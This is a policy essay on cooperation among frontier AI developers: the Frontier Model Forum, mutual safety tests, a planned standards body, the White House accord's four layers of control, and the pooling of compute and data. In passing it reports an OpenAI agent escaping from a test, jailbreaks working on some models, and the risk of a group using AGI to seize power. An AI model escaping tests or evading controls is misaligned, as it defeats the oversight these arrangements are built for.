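Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes reports on how to test models and manage severe risks, and it runs a fund for outside safety research.

Its members' 2025 information-sharing agreement covers weaknesses in models (such as a trick that defeats a safeguard), threats (such as an attempt to steal a model), and capabilities that could endanger the public. If one company finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to culture a pathogen, for example, the others can test the same prompt on their own models.

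The agreement suits a body without penalties, because a company loses little by reporting such a trick. It is less suited to embarrassing news, because a company that has just lost control of its agents risks lawsuits if its report leaks, and the Forum has no inspectors to find out if the company keeps quiet.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company switched off some of its external safeguards so that the tests would measure the models themselves, and both published their results in August.

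| | Anthropic tested OpenAI's models | OpenAI tested Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Favourable results | o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests | The models were good at putting their developer's instructions above a user's |
| Unfavourable results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much readier to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or weapons | The models declined up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, and some jailbreaks worked better on them than on o3 |

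Rivals inspect each other diligently because they have a strong incentive to find faults, and each company brought tests that the other had not designed. But neither company had to fix what the other found, and the tests had no pass mark.

That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. It promised to keep access open for safety tests. A permanent scheme of mutual testing would need either a rule against withdrawing access during a dispute or a neutral body to run the tests.

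### From a supervised body to a private one

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a neutral body of this kind on 14 July 2026. Developers would at first voluntarily share their models with it for testing, up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped it would be working before the end of the year. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the tests revealed major risks. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

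He modeled his proposal on FINRA. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who endorsed the idea within a week. Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Under Amodei's plan, a developer could not escape a bad result by resigning, but Congress would have to create the agency, so an industry body could begin sooner.

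The government at first seemed willing to supervise such a body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An executive order was drafted but went no further because too few administration officials supported it.

The companies carried on without the government. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Their talks therefore began before Amodei's public call to slow down. On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies intended to start the body on their own by the end of the year or early in 2027.

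Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). As of September, the companies had not settled its enforcement powers, and by early December they had not announced a launch.

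The plan is still associated with FINRA, but it has lost government supervision, which makes the two less alike than the association suggests. Brokers obey FINRA because they cannot trade without it, and the SEC keeps FINRA from favouring its members. The Standards Authority would have neither that power over developers nor a government supervisor. Meta, which is not one of the founders, could ignore it, and a founder that disliked a test result could leave. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller developer, raised a different complaint, calling the leading laboratories a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

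Cohere did accept common standards elsewhere. In November 2026 it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and six other companies in the Paris call for AI safety and security, which six governments also backed. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

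### Four layers of control

The American government chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Each company promised four layers of control, which are listed in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

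1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company acts on them.

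If an agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the first layer should raise an alarm. If the alarm failed, the internal team or the auditor should find out why, and the directors should hear about it even if managers would prefer otherwise.

The accord has no stated penalty, and its original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

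| Date | What should be ready |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house safety monitoring team, an outside auditor under contract, and a published schedule for the technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic company standards for the controls and, if possible, a compliance review by the board's independent committee |

Dates make the promises easier to check, since the test is whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will judge them against, and probably before the Standards Authority can certify anyone. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

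Each company also picks its own auditor. The accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, and the auditors report to the client's own directors. Unless a company publishes the findings, its rivals learn little about whether it is keeping the accord, and they get little of the assurance that would let them be more careful themselves. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in would give rivals more assurance, because some can publish what they find.

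The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they accepted that lawmakers might later make the four layers legally binding. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Basu describes the Trump adviser David Sacks as treating the job as finished.

The task force gives the accord some official backing. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and hacks. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

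The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is another leader of the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). His agency can pursue companies that deceive consumers about their safety practices, so a false public claim to have met the accord could lead to enforcement action. This is weaker backing than the nuclear regulator gives INPO. In June the government used export controls against Anthropic, showing that it can take a model off the market, but it has not tied that power to the accord.

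### Handling a dangerous discovery together

Rivals may also need to cooperate at short notice on a problem that no standard covers. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. Researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet.

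According to the statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. Post-quantum methods are meant to withstand future quantum computers and use different mathematics, which these weaknesses do not affect.

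Staying silent would have worked only if both companies did it. If either had published its method to claim credit for the discovery, attackers could have used it before banks and governments had changed their systems. The two had strong reasons to agree, because both depend on the same cryptography and each gives up only some publicity by keeping quiet. Of the games discussed earlier, this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

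Anthropic and OpenAI were less willing to stop the research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The joint statement announced no suspension and argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may well be true, but it is also the usual argument against one developer slowing down when others don't.

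On 3 December the government and the accord's six signatories jointly repeated the assessment that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA (2026). But only two companies have publicly promised to handle their findings this way. If a third developer's model found the same weaknesses next month, no industry rule would require that developer to keep its method private. A standing body could turn the steps Anthropic and OpenAI took into a procedure for all its members.

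### How the AI arrangements compare

The table judges each arrangement by the features that INPO and FINRA had and Responsible Care mostly lacked. "Partly" covers a wide range.

| Arrangement | Covers the main rivals | Independent inspection | Serious penalty | Government authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Partly | No | No | No |
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
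| FINRA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Partly | No | No | No |
| Mutual tests of 2025 | No | Partly | No | No |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Partly | Partly | Not settled | No |
| White House accord | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Cryptography statement | No | No | No | Partly |

The accord scores best of the AI arrangements. It includes Meta and xAI, which are not among the Standards Authority's founders, and it has outside auditors and an interested government. But like the original Responsible Care, it lets each company decide how strict its own controls should be. The Standards Authority could fix this by writing the tests and certifying the auditors that the accord's signatories use. The two arrangements would be stronger together than either is now, though a company could still leave both.

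Leaving has to become expensive, which may not require a new regulator. Large customers could insist on buying from members, insurers could charge non-members more, and the US government could make membership a condition of its contracts. In the earlier example, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue gains about $10 million by releasing a model a week early. If auditors catch half of such breaches, membership has to be worth more than $20 million for the threat of losing it to deter them, and a single large government contract could be worth that much.

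The kind of slowdown Hassabis wants the body to coordinate would be much harder to enforce. If it cost the same company a fifth of a year's revenue, or $10 billion, membership would have to be worth more than $20 billion. Few benefits other than permission to operate are worth that much, and only a government can make that permission depend on membership.

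## Pooling compute and building AI jointly

Members of a standards body still build rival models, so each has a reason to hurry. Resource pooling, which means sharing the use or control of compute, data, money or staff, can remove that rivalry, depending on the arrangement. People often confuse three of these arrangements.

Under shared access, members pay for a computing centre together and each runs its own work there. Under joint research, they fund a laboratory and share its results, but keep their own projects and products. In a single joint project, they give up their separate projects and build one system together. Only a single joint project ends the race between its members. Shared access can add competitors to a race, because it gives computing power to organisations that could not otherwise take part.

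The phrase "CERN for AI" adds to the confusion. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where states jointly pay for machines that few could afford alone. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different concepts behind the phrase. In a European Commission announcement (2025), its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called a plan to finance several large computing centres "akin to a CERN for AI". Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* objects that following CERN would mean building one pan-European research centre. The objection is fair, since the planned centres will mainly sell computing time to users with their own projects.

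### What a merged cluster is worth

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A developer that suddenly has *k* times as much compute therefore moves ln *k*/ln 5 years ahead of the trend.

| Pool | Compute compared with the largest member alone | Growth it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A leader and a partner a tenth its size | 1.1 times | 3 weeks |
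| A leader and a partner half its size | 1.5 times | 3 months |
| Two equal members | 2 times | 5 months |
| Three equal members | 3 times | 8 months |
| Five equal members | 5 times | 12 months |

Merging clusters gives a one-time gain, which is larger when compute grows more slowly. If compute grows fourfold a year, merging two equal clusters would be equivalent to six months of growth. Epoch AI expects that the top companies may take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same merger would be equivalent to nine months of growth.

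Distance between sites can cancel the gain from pooling compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an experiment in which spreading the training of a small model over several sites made it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. With a slowdown of 1.7, two equal clusters train a model only 1.18 times as fast as one, saving about five weeks. With a slowdown of 2.3, one cluster alone would finish sooner. The experiment dates from 2022, so the slowdown may be smaller now, but a new site big enough to avoid it would take about two years to build.

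Members can use the gain from pooling to finish a more capable model sooner, or to spend longer on testing without losing their place. Suppose two equal leaders are three months ahead of the nearest outsider. If the lead depended only on compute, merging would extend it to about eight months. That would help, but it is less than the extra year or two Amodei wants.

A merger also reduces the number of competing teams. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, five very hostile teams run a 60 per cent risk of disaster (with µ = 2 and *e* = 1). The risk falls to 50 per cent if two of them merge and to 33 per cent if three merge. The merged team has no extra capability in these calculations, so the risk falls only because there are fewer competitors.

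Cost is another motive for pooling resources. Belfield expected a leading training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which few companies could afford. Industry spending on AI infrastructure is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so cost has become a weaker reason for the largest companies to pool resources. It is still a strong reason for medium-sized countries.

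### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

Fourteen American chip makers formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. Congress had relaxed competition law for joint research in 1984. The US government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and many lent engineers to a shared plant in Austin, Texas.

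SEMATECH's members first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were reluctant to share the processes that set them apart from one another. The consortium turned instead to improving the equipment that all of them bought from suppliers. Three members left in the early 1990s, some unhappy with the change.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members' research spending with that of other American chip makers. They tested whether a consortium commits members to research that each would otherwise leave to others, which should raise spending, or lets them share results and stop duplicating work, which should lower it. They estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 9 per cent, or $300 million a year across the group. Even with the government's $100 million added, total spending fell.

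The estimate is consistent with sharing, but it can't show how much useful research the members gave up along with the duplicated work. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their budgets.

The effect of a similar fall in AI would depend on what the developers pooled. If they pooled safety research and each then shrank its own safety team, the total amount of safety work might fall. If they pooled capability research, they could spend the savings on racing faster. An agreement could address the first problem by requiring each member to keep spending a minimum amount on its own safety work.

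### Europe's shared computing centres

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools money from the European Union and participating countries to buy supercomputers. It has set up 12, and researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on them. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invited consortia to build up to seven much larger centres, called AI gigafactories. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI centre.

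Governments will promise to buy computing time from the gigafactories, which reduces the risk for private investors, but will not own them outright. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports up to €10 billion in public money, which should attract €20 billion or more in private investment. Eighteen EU countries have agreed to buy computing time jointly.

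Contributions have come slowly. The Commission had wanted to invest €20 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to unnamed sources in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The lack of bids by October is weak evidence of low interest, because bidders often wait until the last days. The next delay is stronger evidence of slow contributions, because EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the smaller category of projects to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. Bidders for the larger category now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía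 la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 45 per cent in the twelve weeks between 12 November and 4 February.

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg also launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. A consortium of the states will own it, and it will hire researchers and divide computing time among their projects, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The chip designer AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits have pledged more than €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, and work should start in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

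The seven countries are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running around the clock. The largest known AI data centre, in the United States, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If each European processor matches an H100, the countries' contribution would be less than 1 per cent of that capacity. It could support research into new methods, which is the laboratory's stated aim, but not a frontier language model. The founders have not settled who may reuse the laboratory's models.

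### Four designs for a joint project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose making a single secure laboratory the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Countries that signed the treaty would make cloud companies block any training run outside the laboratory above a set limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so the ban would have stopped every leading company even then. MAGIC would start with models at about GPT-4's level, redesign them until it could prove them safe, and only then make them more capable. *Taking control* (2023) adds that a worldwide cap on compute would let MAGIC do its research without racing anyone.

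The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution that would leave rival developers free to continue. Universities and companies across Europe would do some of its research, and in-house teams would do the sensitive work. The institution would publish its models' weights (the learned numbers needed to run them) while the models were fairly harmless. As they became more dangerous, it would license the weights to vetted firms, and eventually keep the weights to itself and sell only access to the models. By the earlier distinction, this is joint research, which would not reduce the number of racers and might one day produce another frontier developer.

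The research organisation Forethought proposes a model for international AGI governance based on Intelsat, the body that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. Private companies built the satellites under contract. Intelsat covered every continent within five years, and the Soviet rival, set up in 1971, stayed small.

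Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure for nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to train models three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise build. On the current trend, that would put the project 8 or 17 months ahead. The plan would speed up AI development at first. Forethought accepts this in return for a lead large enough to let the project stop and start development.

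In Belfield's allied partnership, the United States, its allies and private companies would first order the next generation of AI chips together and train one model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build larger clusters and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects. The partnership would get the newest chips first, or all of them for a time, instead of banning rivals. Other developers would work with older chips or build on the partnership's models.

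| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Signatory states | EU, member countries and companies; €30–35 billion over three years | Founders invest in proportion to their shares; others can buy in | United States, allies and companies |
| Who decides | Not settled | Representatives of member countries set strategy; managers run daily work | United States has 52% of votes; major decisions need wider support | US government, after consulting the others |
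| Who holds the weights | The laboratory, cut off from the internet | The public at first, later vetted firms, finally only the institution | Founders, each with an encrypted part | The project, and possibly licensed bodies in member countries |
| Who benefits | All signatories, equitably | European companies and the public | Investors by share; 10% for countries that obey the limits | United States first, then partners |
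| What happens to outsiders | Ban on large training runs, limits on chip exports | They can carry on; some may join | Access and a small share if they obey, no AI trade if they don't | Later access to chips; possible agreements with adversaries |

Belfield also ranks three ways of building advanced AI: by private companies, by one national government or by a US-led allied project.

| What a project should offer | Best | Second | Worst |
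|---|---|---|---|
| Wide acceptance as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Protection against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| No release before thorough testing | Allied | National | Private |
| Little pressure to race | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of violent conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk that its owners abuse it | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

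The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria and last on feasibility. These ranks are Belfield's judgements, and several depend on how the project makes decisions. For example, Belfield expects an allied project to be safer and harder to misuse because several governments would have to go along with it. But Belfield also expects the US government to make the final decisions and the computers to be in the United States. The allies could protest mainly by leaving, and by then the Americans might no longer need them.

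### Contributions, leaks and control

**Contributions.** *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems. One of her principles is that a pool is unstable if members can take from it without contributing. Compute is vulnerable to this because members can't use the same hour of it at once. If five companies share a cluster equally, whatever each has put in, a company that adds 100 chips gets the use of only 20 of them, so it would rather keep all 100 for itself.

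Members can solve this by tying use to contributions, as Intelsat tied investment to use. The richest members then get the most computing time, which suits companies better than it suits small countries. The solution also works less well for safety research, because outsiders benefit from published results whether or not they pay.

**Leaks.** A member that keeps its own project can use the pool's best ideas there and withhold its own, as SEMATECH's members were inclined to do. Forethought would forbid members to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations on their own without permission, and inspectors would check that the models they did train could not automate AI research. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide researchers into separate groups, bar them from similar work after they leave and threaten prison for those who reveal secrets. They admit that even safety research could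 be dangerous if it leaked. For example, a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much stronger.

Belfield describes government facilities with strict security, where staff work in windowless rooms without personal devices and need approval to travel to conferences. AI companies would lose recruits and work more slowly under such rules. Each additional country also brings more people who might pass on secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, was perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

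Junior partners in a joint AI project could be treated as Britain and Canada were in the Manhattan Project. The two countries handed over research and scientists but had no say in decisions, and after the war the United States refused them access to the bomb. Belfield thinks American allies have more bargaining power today, because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Allies could withhold these from a purely American project or start their own, although countries that rely on American troops for their defence might not dare to.

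Forethought's proposal gives the allies formal powers. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The rule about founders is essential because the United States could otherwise reach two-thirds alone in some cases. Companies may buy some or all of the 23 per cent of shares on sale, but only countries can vote. If companies bought the full 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the rule about founders.

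Allies should insist on the terms they need before a joint AGI project succeeds. Intelsat's founders agreed quickly because they promised to revise the terms later, and the revised agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Forethought likewise proposes settling permanent terms later, within five years of AGI or in 2045 if that comes sooner. But the United States lost little by giving up votes over satellites. A country that dominated a successful AGI project would have far more to lose, and the others would have less to bargain with.

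### Power without a rival

A joint project that ended the race would also remove the competitors that could keep it in check. Whoever controlled the project might gain a decisive economic and military advantage over everyone else, including the citizens of its member states. This risk is more serious than inefficiency because a slow project can speed up later, but a group that used AGI to seize power might be impossible to remove.

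One of Forethought's main hesitations about an international project is the risk of concentrated power, which it thinks is greater than with well-regarded private companies that are well regulated. It expects an international project to be safer than a purely American government one, because each country would fear domination by the others and demand checks. It also wants to forbid training the AI to be loyal to any one country or person.

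Its physical safeguards are more unusual. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Forethought also proposes splitting the weights, "if technically feasible", so that no country could decrypt the complete set unless six of the nine founders agreed. These measures would make it hard for one government to take over quietly. However, a model's weights have to be in usable form wherever the model runs, so the host government could try to seize them there, unless the chips kept them secret. It could also try to disable the switches first.

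*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests seven safeguards in case the United States centralises AGI development, without taking a position on whether governments should do so. Several would slow the project when danger appeared. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever compute rose by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders had time to react. Either staff or leaders could order an emergency pause, and the project would need evidence that it was safe to continue before each new stage. It would also limit how far AI systems could speed up its own research.

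Other safeguards are meant to check the project's leaders. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Auditors would examine how the project handles danger, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe so that managers did not assess the risks of their own work. Of the two remaining divisions, one would monitor rival countries and prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power, and the other would develop ways to verify an international agreement.

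These measures seem better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. An expert board could stop a project leader who was moving too fast, but a government determined to misuse AGI could ignore the board or replace its members. Foreign governments that each hold part of the weights are harder to replace. A joint project would probably need both kinds of protection.

Centralisation could also make research worse. If the only laboratory chose the wrong approach to safety, no competitor would be pursuing a better one. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress, and suggest that MAGIC could consist of up to nine coordinated laboratories with their own scientific directions. That would preserve some variety but give spies more targets.

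### Races between blocs

A project that unites one group of countries may turn a race between companies into a race between blocs. Belfield writes that a country that could not win such a race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or use threats, espionage and sabotage. He argues that an allied project would frighten such a country less than a purely American one, since Washington could hardly persuade several governments and companies to secretly join a surprise attack. The project would also produce risk assessments for its members and could share edited versions with rivals.

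China might still see little difference. Both Belfield and Forethought would give a group of American allies first claim on the best chips. Forethought invites China to join as an ordinary member. It also sets aside 10 per cent of the project for countries that stop training frontier models, even if they don't join, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project. It would also get limited access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. That seems a poor exchange for giving up a place near the frontier, unless China's leaders thought that the race was very dangerous or that they were sure to lose it.

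Europe's recent projects show how easily pooling becomes a way to compete. In December 2026, eight large companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, promised to work together on AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron presented their plans as part of a race with the United States and China that Europe could win. Even friendly neighbours can be left out, including Switzerland, home to the original CERN. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* quotes the European Commission as saying that the gigafactories are normally for EU countries. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, would make Switzerland a founding member.

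MAGIC would avoid a contest between blocs if the United States and China both joined. But they would have to share their most valuable technology, or at least stop developing it separately.

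## Pooling data among competitors

Unlike computing time, pooled data isn't used up when members use it, though somebody still has to pay to collect, clean and store it. Contributors lose exclusivity, since rivals may use their data to improve competing products.

### Three ways to combine data

The simplest method is a shared dataset that every member can read and copy. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes one example, the European project eTRANSAFE, in which pharmaceutical companies shared drug safety information from more than 10,000 studies. Such sharing is hard to reverse, because a member that leaves can't take back what the others have copied.

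Members can instead give their data to a trusted intermediary, which returns only results, such as a trained model or a count of similar accidents. One version is the data trust, in which, Garrido-Merchán explains, a trustee controls the data and must act in the interests of the people the data describes. The intermediary sees all the members' data, so a single break-in could expose all of it.

Federated learning trains one model on data held by several parties without moving the raw data to one place. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how ten drug companies did this in a project called MELLODDY.

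1. Every company started with an identical copy of the shared part of the model.
2. Each ran a small batch of its own records through its copy and calculated which changes to the model's weights would reduce the errors.
3. Each disguised its changes with random numbers and sent them to a central server.
4. The server added up the disguised changes and sent back the total.
5. Every company applied the same combined change to its copy, and the next round began.

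The disguise works because the random numbers cancel out. Suppose companies A, B and C want to change one weight by 2, 5 and −1. A and B secretly agree on the number 40, A and C on 15, and B and C on 8. In each pair, one company adds the number and the other subtracts it. A sends 2 + 40 + 15 = 57, B sends 5 − 40 + 8 = −27, and C sends −1 − 15 − 8 = −24. The total is 6, the same as without the disguise, but the server can't tell what change each company wanted. MELLODDY's companies also added a mask that only they could remove, so the server couldn't read the total either.

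Without these precautions, someone who saw a single company's changes in federated learning could tell with over 90 per cent accuracy whether the company had trained on a particular molecule. The combined changes may still reveal that somebody used the molecule, but not which company did.

That protection is weaker in a small group. With only two members, each can subtract its own changes from the total to get the other's. When a member leaves a larger group, the others can compare the totals before and after to infer something about its changes. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so federated learning would hide less there than it did among ten drug companies.

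### Why sharing can leave models no better

Suppose a party collects *n* records to estimate something, such as how often a safeguard fails. Its error is σ²/*n*, where σ² measures how much the records vary, and each record costs *c*. The party wants to minimise

σ²/*n* + *cn*.

It keeps collecting until one more record would reduce the error by only as much as the record costs, which happens at *n* = √(σ²/*c*). With σ² = 100 and *c* = 0.01, it collects 100 records.

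Now suppose four such parties share everything they collect, but each decides for itself how much to collect. Once the pool holds 100 records, another one would reduce each party's error by about 0.01. That only just covers the cost to the party that collects it, so collection stops. But the same record would reduce the four parties' combined error by 0.04. The group would do best to collect 200 records, the pool size *N* at which 4 × 100/*N*² = 0.01.

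| Arrangement | Records each party collects | Records each party can use | Error | Error plus collection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Sharing, with each party deciding for itself | 25 | 100 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Best for the group | 50 | 200 | 0.5 | 1 |

Sharing data saves the parties money, because together they no longer collect four times as much as each can use. But their estimates are no more accurate than before. That is a poor result if the purpose is safety, because the public benefits from fewer errors, not from the savings.

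Nothing in the example guarantees the equal division of work shown in the table. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove that if costs differ, only the party with the lowest cost contributes. If one of the four could collect records for 0.009 each instead of 0.01, it would collect about 105 and the others none. They also show that a problem too expensive for any party to tackle alone remains unsolved even when all of them share freely.

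### Making access depend on contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues propose giving better models to parties that contribute more data. A party that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. For each record beyond that amount, the party gets an improvement worth slightly more than the record's cost, until it receives the full model.

In the four-party example, each party would contribute about 187 records under this rule, making a pool of about 746, and the error would fall from 1 to 0.13. But each party's error and collection cost would still add up to 2, the same as without sharing. Karimireddy and colleagues designed the rule to collect as much data as possible, so the whole gain from cooperation goes into accuracy. Customers and the public benefit, but the parties have almost no reason to join.

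A minimum contribution would suit the parties better. If anyone who supplies 50 records gets the full pool and anyone who supplies fewer gets nothing, each party prefers supplying 50, at a total cost of 1, to working alone at a cost of 2. The pool then reaches 200, the best size for the group. Whoever sets the minimum needs to know roughly what records cost and how useful they are. Both rules also treat all records as equally valuable, and neither prevents a party from inventing records.

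More recent proposals use payments. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) considers parties whose data differ and proposes reimbursing each for the cost of the samples it supplies. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) bases rewards on a score for each party's contribution instead of on the accuracy of the shared model. This removes free riding, but an equilibrium remains in which nobody makes any effort. Karimireddy and colleagues find a similar equilibrium for problems that no party would tackle alone, and suggest that the organiser start the pool with some of its own data.

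Free riding takes a different form when parties need to reach a fixed target. *One for One, or All for All* (Avrim Blum and colleagues, 2021) calls an arrangement stable if no party would want to reduce its own contribution, and envy-free if no party would rather have another's share of the work. If the four parties above each need an error of 1, they need 100 records between them. If each contributes 25, the arrangement is stable and envy-free. If one party supplies all 100, the arrangement is still stable but not envy-free, because that party would rather supply nothing, as the others do.

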